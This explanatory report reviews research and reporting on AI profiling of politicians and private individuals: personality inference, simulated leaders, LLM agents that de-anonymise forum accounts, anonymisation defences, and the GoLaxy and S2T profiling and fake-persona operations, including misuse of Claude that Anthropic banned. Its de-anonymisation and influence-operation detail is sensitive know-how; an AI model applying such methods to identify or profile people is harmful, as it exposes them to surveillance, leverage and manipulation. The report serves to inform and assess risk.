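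Politicians' own questionnaire answers are an imperfect standard too. The Danish members of parliament rated themselves 0.82 on average for honesty-humility, on a scale from 0 to 1, but someone willing to manipulate others might also be willing to give a flattering answer. Birkenmaier and Lechner suggest treating such questionnaires as another kind of public self-description.

Surveys like these still show how politicians as a group differ from the public and how they differ from one another. Conservative politicians, for instance, often score lower on agreeableness and openness than their opponents and higher on conscientiousness. Researchers could also use the surveys to test a language model fairly, by comparing its estimate of each politician's personality with that politician's own answers. Neither Pipal nor Birkenmaier and Lechner ran that test.

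### The reputation problem

Well-known politicians pose a further difficulty because a model's training text already includes a great deal about them. Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, showed how much of a figure's perceived personality a model can reproduce from a name alone. They asked 600 people to rate the Big Five traits of public figures, and kept the 226 figures whom enough people recognised. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the ratings from the 12,288 numbers that represented each name in OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested it only on figures left out of the fitting.

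The predictions correlated with the public's ratings at 0.78 to 0.88, after a correction for noise in the ratings. Some of this correlation came from simple facts about each person, such as sex, age and popularity. When Cao and Kosinski controlled for these, the correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.70, which is still high.

In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (September 2024), Cao and Kosinski did without the statistical model. They gave ChatGPT-4 a public figure's name and asked how far most people would agree with statements about that person. Its answers correlated with the average human rating at between 0.76 and 0.87, compared with 0.56 to 0.66 for individual human raters, so the model predicted the average rating better than individual raters did.

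These numbers measure agreement with a person's reputation, but someone selling profiles could easily quote them as proof of accuracy because they are far higher than the 0.3 for ordinary social media users. Cao and Kosinski acknowledge that the opinions and descriptions in a model's training text may not reflect public figures' actual personalities. The ratings also depended heavily on how much raters liked each person. Across the 226 public figures, likability correlated with perceived agreeableness at 0.89, so a model could do well on agreeableness largely by predicting who is popular.

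A politician's reputation is some evidence of personality, since people often base it on what they have seen the politician do. But a foreign ministry that asks a model about a famous president may receive a summary of press coverage it has already read. Giving the model the president's speeches does not solve the problem, because the model may recognise the speaker and interpret the text to fit the reputation. This was less likely in the German study, whose model judged one sentence at a time. Experts' opinions are not an independent check on the result if the experts relied on the same press coverage.

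A model has little reputation to repeat when it profiles an obscure official, but it may rely on cruder associations instead. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model outputs about many politicians and found no consistent grouping by ideology. The most similar outputs overwhelmingly concerned politicians with similar names, often the same first name, such as Piotr or Brian. Some outputs also formed small clusters by nationality, including Japanese, Ukrainian and Russian ones. The audit did not measure personality, but it suggests that an official's name can influence what a model writes when the model has little information about that official.

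### Simulated leaders

Chatbots can imitate leaders as well as profile them, and the CIA has built one that does. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a January 2025 New York Times article, reports that the agency spent two years developing virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers that analysts can question. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, called the chatbot a "fantastic example" of an app that the agency had deployed quickly and cheaply.

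The report gives no figures on accuracy. Nover notes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the agency did not reveal what technology the tool uses or whether contractors helped build it. The tool may also draw on secret intelligence, which an outsider would not have.

In 2024 Mulchandani told reporters that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from", according to Fortune (2024). He was discussing a different CIA system, which writes annotated summaries of open sources, so an analyst can trace a sentence in a summary to a document. A simulated leader would struggle to meet this standard because its answers are the model's predictions. If a virtual president says he would accept a ceasefire, there may be no document to which an analyst can trace that answer.

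An analyst's feeling that a simulated leader is true to life is also poor evidence that the simulation is accurate. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* reports an experiment in which a language model impersonated well-known guests on *Question Time*, a British television debate programme, and answered the audience's questions in their place. A representative sample of 948 people in Britain rated the invented answers above the real ones on all three qualities in the title.

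### How well simulations predict real people

Researchers can properly test simulations of people who agree to take part. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's survey answers.

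The first version of the study became famous for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this means that the simulations reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when asked the same questions again two weeks later, not that the simulations got 85% of the answers right. The researchers made this comparison because people do not answer surveys consistently.

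Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. They report the raw figures for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short self-description by the person | 59.7% |
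| Demographic facts such as age, sex and party | 60.4% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview plus the person's answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview clearly helped, but a relative score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75% of people's own consistency (59.3 divided by 79.5).

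The simulated Big Five scores correlated with people's own at 0.86 when the model had both the interview and the survey answers, and at 0.73 when it had only demographic facts. The second figure seems implausibly high compared with the results from social media, probably because Park and colleagues calculate correlations within each person, across questions or traits, as a later group of researchers pointed out. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that gives everyone the same typical profile can get a high correlation without distinguishing between people. The demographic simulations had the same average error as giving everyone the average score. With the interview and survey answers, the error fell from 0.65 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale, so these answers did capture something individual.

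In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", simulations of particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The average correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real answers was 0.20, against 0.145 for simulations given only demographic facts. At 0.20, a twin would put someone on the correct side of the median about 56% of the time. The twins' answers were no closer to people's actual answers than those of the demographic simulations.

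Twins also gave less varied answers than real people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and answered as if they were better informed and more rational. They were less accurate on political questions and on questions where people want to look good, and both kinds matter for officials. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the overall results.

Differences in the questions help reconcile the two studies. Park and colleagues asked standard questions about attitudes and circumstances. Participants had directly stated the answers to about one in ten of these in their interviews, and the answers to another four in ten could be inferred from what they said. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions concerned new situations, about which the twins had little direct information. Simulations seem to do best when the person being simulated has already said something close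 to the answer.

### An official who never sat for an interview

The participants in these experiments cooperated by answering hundreds of questions or talking about their lives for two hours, and they had little reason to deceive the researchers. A foreign official has not done this for an adversary. For a deputy minister with a short official biography, the closest comparison is the simulations based on demographic facts or on a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves. Neither did noticeably better than predicting the most common answer for everyone.

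A prominent politician is a more promising target. The interviews averaged about 6,500 words, and many senior officials have said more than that in public. Park and colleagues found that accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when they removed a random 80% of each transcript, and to 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a list of facts without the person's style of speaking. Most of the benefit therefore came from what people said about themselves, and a long magazine profile or memoir might supply some of the same material. But politicians choose what goes into those, and neither study tested a simulation built from public material.

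The public record is also most informative about what an adversary has least need to simulate. A finance minister's speeches already contain the minister's view of the budget deficit, but they are much less likely to show how the minister would react to a tempting offer or a threat. The closest evidence on such reactions comes from five economic games in which Park and colleagues' participants could win or lose real money by trusting, sharing or cooperating. Simulations that used the participants' interviews were no more accurate than those given only demographic facts, and no simulation was more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice.

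## Identifying people and their private attributes from scattered posts

Models are much better at working out facts about people than at predicting how they will react. Researchers have studied attribute inference, which means deducing unstated facts such as age, income or location from what a person wrote, and de-anonymisation, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a named person. Together, these techniques could let an adversary compile a file on someone who never put the facts in one place.

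### Guessing facts from Reddit comments

For *Beyond Memorization*, an influential early test, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under pseudonyms. Two of the researchers read the comments and recorded what they could about each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The team then asked nine models to guess the same eight attributes.

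GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did so 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. For example, in a comment invented for the paper, the writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly guesses that the writer is in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

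The human labelling took 112 hours, which the researchers valued at about $2,250. GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or roughly 4 cents per person, compared with more than $4 per person for a human reader.

The 85.5% covers only the facts that the human readers were fairly sure of, about two of the eight per person, so it does not mean that GPT-4 could fill in most of a form about anyone. Staab and colleagues had also picked discussion groups where people were likely to reveal such facts. The Reddit users never confirmed the labels, so if a reader and GPT-4 both took a joke literally, the guess would count as correct. The researchers did have reliable answers for a separate set of 1,900 Twitter users, half of them women, and GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 90% of the users.

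Later systems collect far more facts. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used several cooperating models to profile 250 Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. The system produced about 86 facts per person, including some about health and relationships. The researchers estimated that it was 50 times cheaper and 120 times faster than human profilers. They checked 1,000 of the facts by hand. The system had rated nearly all of these 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, and the researchers agreed with every fact rated that highly. But they too were judging what the posts implied, which may be false because some people lie on Reddit.

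### Why weak clues add up

Suppose a country has 40 million adults. An anonymous writer mentions living in a certain city (1 adult in 40), working in a hospital laboratory (1 in 200), raising twins (1 in 50) and keeping bees (1 in 100). Even the rarest clue fits 200,000 people. But if the clues are independent, 1 million people fit the first, 5,000 fit the first two, 100 fit the first three, and only one fits all four. Vaguer clues also work if there are enough of them. Twenty-six independent clues that each fit half the population would single out one person in 67 million (2 to the power of 26).

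Real clues can be correlated, since city dwellers may be less likely to keep bees, and one false or misread clue can rule out the right person. Clues are also spread out, so somebody has to read everything and notice which remarks belong together. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 fictional social media users based on patterns in 318 real accounts. Of the private facts these users exposed, 63% could be found only by combining several posts, and only 8% appeared openly in a single post. The researchers chose these proportions when they designed the accounts, so the figures don't measure what real people reveal.

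In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5 could match a person to their record in a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave the model a few of one person's ratings, with some of the stars and dates slightly altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records belonged to that person. It chose correctly 79% of the time from two ratings, 95% from four and 99% from eight. An older statistical method that experts had designed for this purpose was correct 56% to 60% of the time from two ratings, but more than 90% from four. The model's main advantages were that it was more accurate with very few ratings and needed only plain instructions.

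### From an account to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process on real accounts. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that the agent's answers could be checked. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the user. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and declined to name the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

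A second experiment went in the opposite direction. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, the researchers looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They measured recall, the share of people whose account the system found, and precision, the share of its matches that were right. A stricter system makes fewer matches but gets more of them right. At 99% precision, recall was 45%, compared with 0.1% for an older method that did not use language models to compare profiles. (Their separate analysis of pool size gives 33% for the same precision and number of accounts.)

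Recall fell slowly as the pool of accounts grew. The table shows it at 90% precision.

| Accounts searched | People matched correctly |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% |
| 100 million (projected) | 27.4% |

Each tenfold increase in pool size lowers the figure by about nine percentage points. The last two rows depend on this pattern continuing well beyond the largest pool tested, which nobody has checked.

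How much people reveal matters more than the size of the pool. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each of 9,781 Reddit film fans' posts into two artificial accounts, then tried to match the accounts using only what the fans had written about films. At 90% precision, they matched the accounts of 3% of the fans who had discussed only one film in both accounts and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

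### How far the results carry over

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for people who are trying to hide their identity, because the figures come from people who linked their forum account to their LinkedIn page. They expect the rate of false matches to be similar for both groups.

A bigger problem is that everyone in those tests had an account to find. Suppose an agency compares 10,000 anonymous accounts with a list of officials, and only 100 of the accounts belong to officials on the list. A system that correctly identifies the owners of half of those 100, and wrongly names someone for 1% of the other 9,900, will produce 50 right names and 99 wrong ones.

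An agency could respond by acting only on the most confident matches. From a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that a strict system would still find 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is uncertain because the test included only 5,000 accounts without a match, and it holds only if the system falsely matched none of them. If the true error rate were one in 10,000, a test of that size would probably show no errors, but the system would produce about 11 false matches for every correct one.

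The newest agent study, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), used artificial text about people whose identities were known. A model wrote interviews about work for 822 real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, using facts from their web pages and leaving out their names. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of them. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, identified between 15% and 28% without searching the web, apparently because they had memorized information about these people from their training text.

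The models often suggested several names, and most suggestions were wrong. For the six strongest set-ups, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the models rated as high or very high confidence. These confidence ratings were much more useful than GPT-4o's ratings of its own personality estimates, but they were not reliable everywhere. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the names rated very high were correct, but only 44% of those rated high. Across all set-ups, 90% of the names rated high or very high were correct for professors and 48% for actors. A professor's employer and publications are easy to look up and point to one person, whereas many actors share the same film credits.

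Success rates are far lower on real text that nobody has selected for the purpose. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals, with the names removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work, and Lermen and colleagues named nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. When Wen and Li tried all 1,250 interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up over repeated runs. The model had initially named a person in 72 interviews, usually with high confidence, and 30 of those names failed the repeat test. Even the 43 matches are unconfirmed, because nobody outside Anthropic has the real names. Ko and colleagues had an agent search for the people behind 30 revealing ChatGPT conversations, and it identified only one.

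These low rates are reassuring for a random member of the public, but less so for a group. For adversaries who want access to a ministry, identifying 3% of its staff may be enough if they can tell which matches are correct.

### Why facts are easier than traits

Models' personality scores match people's own answers only loosely. Facts are easier to establish because they leave traces that an investigator can check. If a model tentatively links an account to a particular laboratory technician, the investigator can confirm or rule out the match using a staff page or a local news story. No public register records how anxious the technician is, so a wrong guess about that can go uncorrected indefinitely.

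The system in *GraphProfiler* (2026) makes inferences easier to check by linking each one to the posts behind it. It was right about 87% of the time on a synthetic dataset and 85% on another, and it cited evidence for more than 98% of its guesses. When the researchers deleted the cited posts, its accuracy fell much further than when they deleted the same number at random. This is good evidence that the system had used those posts rather than inventing a justification afterwards.

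The gap between facts and traits comes partly from how researchers measure accuracy. The Reddit studies checked models' guesses against those of other readers of the same comments, who are likely to draw the same conclusions, while most personality studies checked them against the person's own answers. But this difference in scoring cannot explain the Hacker News results, because those researchers knew who each person was.

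### Staff, relatives and second accounts

A minister's speeches need no de-anonymising, and they rarely mention the minister's home, health or debts. Casual posts reveal more, whether they come from the minister's pseudonymous account or from people around the minister. A driver's running routes, a daughter's holiday pictures and an aide's complaints about late trains could together expose an address or a routine that the minister has never mentioned.

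None of these studies examined officials' families or offices, so applying the findings to them is an extrapolation. The closest evidence is the LinkedIn experiment, which started from a known person and looked for an account under another name. Someone interested in a single ministry could also work from a list of a few hundred employees, which makes matching easier but increases the risk of attributing a stranger's posts to an employee. A state that can match people through its own records has less need for these methods.

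Once someone attaches a name to an account, everything in it can be linked to that person. Ko and colleagues showed this with search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They selected 40 promising histories, and their agent put names to ten. They point out that past searches about illness, money trouble or a family crisis can then be tied to a known person and could be used as leverage. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could identify decision makers and important employees this way and befriend them online. Based on the researchers' costs, trying to name the owners of 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, not counting the time needed to check the results.

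### Rewriting text to protect its author

The simplest defence is to remove names, places, dates and similar details, but this works poorly against a model that can draw inferences from the remaining text. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove such details from the Reddit comments in their study, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%. The tool helped most where people had stated a fact outright, and helped little where the clues were subtlest, such as regional slang.

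*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 anonymisation tools on synthetic texts about people with realistic combinations of characteristics. It counted a person as re-identified if a model could still recover a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other facts to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people in the United States. After anonymisation, the re-identification risk was still 44% when the original text stated the facts in a standard form and 69% when it expressed them in unusual ways. No tool eliminated the risk. Rare details contributed most to it, so a tool could remove most of the facts and still leave the one that made the person identifiable.

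A stronger approach uses one model to infer personal details from the text and another to rewrite the passages that reveal them. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab's group used three rounds of this process to reduce a model's accuracy at guessing attributes from 66.3% to 45.3%. Krčo and colleagues found that the approach works very well when the rewriter knows exactly which facts to hide, and less well when it has only a general list. It also requires a capable model. According to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), rewriting can ruin a text's usefulness when done with small models on a person's own computer, which someone with sensitive information might prefer to use.

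Wen and Li compared several defences against agents that could search the web. They used 143 of their interviews that at least one set-up had already identified. The table shows how many people the agents still identified, both on average across 12 set-ups and with the best-performing one.

| Defence | Average | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 62.0% | 85.3% |
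| Mask them and paraphrase the rest | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Delete the passages most likely to identify the person | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

False details kept every set-up from naming the right person in only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some of the models treated the details as transcription errors because they contradicted the rest of the text, and still named the right person. Officials can hardly use this defence anyway, because they would have to put falsehoods in their public statements.

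Writing style can also help identify people. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell who had written a message to a chatbot. At a 10% false-match rate, the attacker linked at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users in a set of programming chats, but for about 10% in a set of general chats. Rewriting the messages still left users largely vulnerable.

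Another option is to add text that disrupts the model doing the profiling. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes text that can be added to the end of a post to make a model refuse to guess the writer's attributes or guess them wrongly. An adversary could presumably delete the added text or switch to another model.

All of these defences have to be in place before anyone copies the text. An aide who has posted freely for ten years can delete the posts but not other people's copies. Lermen and colleagues, for example, built one of their Reddit tests from archives that anyone can download.

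## Commercial profiling systems: GoLaxy and S2T

Governments can hire companies to profile foreigners. The best-documented example is GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that sells software for monitoring and steering public opinion. In August 2025, American news outlets reported that it had compiled profiles of more than a hundred members of Congress. Leaked company files support reports that GoLaxy collected data on a very large scale, but they contain much less evidence that it could describe anyone's character or that its work changed anyone's mind.

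### The leak

In April 2025 a security researcher sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to a set of PDFs in Chinese. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how Goldstein pasted passages into a language model that night to work out what they were. The 399 pages included technical diagrams, slides and photographs of well-known Americans. He brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan. Benson was sceptical at first, but came to see the files as evidence of a new kind of propaganda.

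The leaker was apparently an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

Few outsiders could check the story when it broke, and Axios said in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that it could not independently verify the documents. In September 2025 the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) put nearly 400 pages of the documents online, and Goldstein and Benson invited the public to examine them in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

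The files are probably genuine. Former American officials told the Times that US spy agencies had separate information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. After the Times contacted GoLaxy, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. But the files could still contain exaggerated claims.

### A company and a state laboratory

GoLaxy's ownership casts doubt on its statement to the Times that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no government affiliation. According to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, holds 20% of the company. The largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker on the US export blacklist. In all, government entities own almost a third of GoLaxy, directly or through other firms.

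The leaked files show that the company and the institute worked closely together. In one design document, GoLaxy staff wrote that a laboratory would supply the servers and the user data. The company's main propaganda system also appears in a presentation that the institute's laboratory gave to leaders of the academy.

The Wire China lists the internet regulators of Tibet and Qinghai among GoLaxy's customers. Another customer appears in procurement records only as "A Unit", a label that Chinese military and intelligence bodies often use to hide their identity.

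GoLaxy is one of many such firms. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), an analysis for the German Marshall Fund, traces the industry to the Communist Party's fear of public anger at home. In 2016 the central government required official bodies at every level to respond quickly to online criticism. Courts, hospitals and universities then bought software to watch for it. Most of the business is still domestic, but even small cities with little contact abroad now want their suppliers to cover Western platforms.

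### From data to fake people

Goldstein and Benson described GoLaxy's methods in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*. In their account, the company's systems mine social media and build a changing psychological profile of each user, covering values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. AI personas then draw the user into what seems like an ordinary conversation and tailor their messages to the profile. Goldstein and Benson acknowledged that the documents contained no specific examples of these conversations.

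The company's own description is less intimate. In a presentation from about 2020, GoLaxy's researchers divided the work of their "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, into four steps:

1. Collect news and posts about a region and group them into political events.
2. Find the main people behind an event and describe their behaviour, habits, political leanings and opinions.
3. Help staff write responses, for example by continuing a text or rewording it in several ways.
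4. Publish the responses through fake accounts.

The researchers put the number of these accounts at several hundred, spread across Twitter, Facebook and Telegram.

Some of the tailoring was based on the fake accounts' own personas. In slides about managing the accounts, GoLaxy gave each invented person a nationality, interests and political views, and matched the account's activity to these. This could make an account more believable, but it doesn't require knowing anything about the people who read its posts.

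Some news reports also mixed up technology from different years. Axios reported that GoLaxy had created personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and had allegedly used those personas before Taiwan's election in January 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did not release that model until January 2025. GoLaxy adopted DeepSeek's technology later, so its operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan are not evidence of what the newer model adds.

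### The 117 members of Congress

News reports disagree about who the 117 lawmakers are. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) described them as "sitting" members, while The Record called them Republicans. The Times, in the most precise account, reported that GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, including Byron Donalds, Chip Roy and Andy Biggs, and that every representative listed in the documents was a Republican. This version is probably right, since a list several years old would include people who have left office. The Times said GoLaxy had probably collected information on Democrats too.

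The company also claimed to follow more than 2,000 other American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters, as well as journalists, scholars and entrepreneurs.

These numbers count the people who interested GoLaxy but don't measure how much it knew about them. According to the Times, the documents do not show how detailed the data on American politicians might be or what the company did with it. A "profile" could be a long character study or little more than a photograph and a list of accounts.

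The best clue to the word's meaning is how GoLaxy used it elsewhere. The table shows what GoLaxy planned to put into profiles, according to three of its own design and project documents.

| Project | Planned contents of a profile |
|---|---|
| Profiles of Twitter users in Hong Kong | Account details, sex, age, occupation, location and education |
| Group analysis module for the propaganda system | Account details such as name, birthday and location; follower and post counts; level of activity; keywords and topics |
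| Page on a public figure in a monitoring system (March 2024) | Biography, education, career, family and other contacts; linked accounts; the number, tone and subjects of public statements; press coverage |

None of these lists includes personality traits, motives or weaknesses. The most ambitious list, from March 2024, describes a dossier with some statistics about what the person has said. GoLaxy planned to take much of the biography from Wikidata, a free public database. If the profiles of Congress followed the same design, they would mostly contain public information in a convenient form. The family and contact lists could still help someone look for leverage.

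GoLaxy did record one kind of belief, people's political views. Goldstein and Benson found maps of Taiwanese government institutions marked with their political tendencies, attitudes to China and GPS coordinates, along with profiles of more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people. A client in Beijing may care more about an official's view of China than about their extraversion.

In the presentation from about 2020, the researchers also claimed an initial ability in "group psychological profiling". A separate research proposal listed psychological vulnerability analysis as one of the topics to work on. Neither passage explains how the profiling would work or gives any measure of its accuracy.

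The archive also contains an undated requirements form covering senior politicians, army leaders, tribal chiefs and religious leaders in countries including Pakistan, Iraq and Nigeria. The form is largely about risks to Chinese-funded projects, such as coups, border conflicts and changes in tax policy, and a good dossier may be enough for that purpose.

### Hong Kong and Taiwan

The evidence for data collection is strong. In an undated progress report, GoLaxy's partners at the institute said their database held 32 million Twitter accounts and 246 million tweets. Using inferred locations, they had picked out more than 170,000 accounts that might belong to people in Hong Kong, and they hoped to profile 200,000 of the city's roughly 750,000 Twitter users.

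GoLaxy also claimed to have used such data to choose targets. The company said it searched 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts when China imposed a national security law on the city in 2020, and identified more than 3,000 main participants in the debate and over 100 opinion leaders. Goldstein and Benson write that it then used an "army of fake profiles" to attack these people's views. In the presentation, the researchers described rapid rebuttal as a function of the system but gave no figures for replies sent or people reached. These accounts are better evidence that GoLaxy selected targets than that it ran a large campaign against them.

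The archive includes a weekly GoLaxy report on Taiwan dated 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election. In it, the company counted about 634,000 posts and reactions and charted the attention each political camp received. GoLaxy ended the report by advising the reader to mobilise an "online army" to counter claims that the opposition Kuomintang was selling Taiwan out to China. The Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy used its system to generate and distribute such messages automatically.

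The weekly report also gives a rare look at the quality of GoLaxy's analysis. The closest it comes to a character study is a remark, summarized from Taiwanese commentary, that one candidate's eloquence made up for his running mate's lack of charm and debating skill. The analysts expected Ko Wen-je, the third-party candidate, to be marginalized as the race narrowed to the two main parties, but he won about 26% of the vote.

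Evidence that GoLaxy's work had any effect is even weaker. Its researchers boasted of "certain political effects", but only within the Chinese government departments that used the system. According to the Times, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's Covid policies, apparently with little result. Former officials and experts disagreed about whether its work in Taiwan had any effect. The ruling party that Beijing opposed kept the presidency but came out of the election weaker, and many other things could explain that result.

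Former officials told the Times that they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence campaign in the United States. Defense One quotes Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, telling Nextgov/FCW that it "remains unclear" whether AI increases the impact of such operations. *The GoLaxy Revelations*, a podcast discussion by Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025), also discusses how hard it is to measure their effectiveness. Experiments on whether tailored messages persuade people are a better guide to effectiveness than the leaked files.

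### What GoLaxy told its own staff

Much of the archive consists of attempts to win money or support, so the writers had reason to make the system sound impressive. The presentation to the academy's leaders ended with a request for more resources. The research proposal used Cambridge Analytica's inflated reputation as part of its case for funding. It credited the company with helping Donald Trump win in 2016 and with an important role in Ukraine's Orange Revolution, which took place in 2004, years before the company existed.

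In about 2020, GoLaxy claimed that the Ministry of State Security and several military and government bodies were already using parts of its propaganda system, but its internal plans were more modest. A plan for 2021 put off identifying the system's core users until 2022 or 2023. A table of sales targets for 2020 gave the company's security department a goal of 42 million yuan (about $6 million) and assigned more than half of it to three salespeople who had not yet been hired.

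In another set of slides, staff considered how to be useful to government clients. They complained that they lacked special data and practical cases, and that their analysis was too shallow. They proposed focusing on a single election in Hong Kong, adapting other people's technology where possible, and having humans and algorithms write comments together. Even those presenting to the academy admitted that the system still fell short of what the state needed.

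Ohlberg reads the archive similarly. She notes that researchers found that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage, with no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy seems to have been short of money and to have struggled to create personas on Facebook. She warns against exaggerating what such firms can do, but also against underestimating them, because generative AI helps with their shortage of staff who write well in foreign languages. Most of the dated documents are at least three years old, so GoLaxy may have improved considerably since then.

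The company's denials go too far in the other direction. GoLaxy told the Times that it had created no bot network or psychological profiling tool, but its researchers had told the academy's leaders that they had hundreds of bot accounts and an initial ability to profile groups psychologically. If the denial is true, the researchers misled those leaders. GoLaxy also said that it relied mainly on open sources "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". That could be narrowly true if it gathered data on everyone and picked out the officials later.

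### S2T's pilot

Most of what outsiders know about GoLaxy comes from what the company wrote about itself. The evidence about a second vendor comes from Anthropic, which could see part of a system in use. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an account, labeled GTG-54009, that Anthropic banned in June 2026. Anthropic concluded that the user was working for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor.

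The user was building a surveillance platform to study social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, probably for Arabic-speaking customers. They gave Claude, Anthropic's model, about 25 posts at a time. For each batch, Claude returned details such as the writers' location, political leanings and demographic group (urban, rural, clerical, military, youth or diaspora), with a confidence rating for each. The platform also sorted Iranians abroad into supporters and opponents of the government.

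This is industrialized attribute inference, and it has little to do with personality. The final product was a briefing in formal Arabic, styled as an official government document, that broke down public sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counterarguments. Such a briefing can be useful even if many individual labels are wrong, but using those labels to pick out individual opponents is much riskier.

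The user also had Claude write posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics, in Persian, Arabic, English and German. Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts, which it believes the user was preparing for later use.

Anthropic compared this activity with an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in leaked Colombian military files and reported on in February 2023. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect lists of members, followed by phishing and attacks on people's devices. The advertised capabilities closely matched what Anthropic observed, so S2T was apparently trying to build at least some of them. But Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets. S2T may also have other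 systems that do not use Claude, which Anthropic could not see.

### What the confidence ratings are worth

A confidence rating is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that findings rated 90% certain are right about 90% of the time. Developers can check this by testing the system on people whose details are already known. Anthropic does not report that S2T's system passed such a test, and without one, users cannot know how often the findings that the model rates 90% certain are right.

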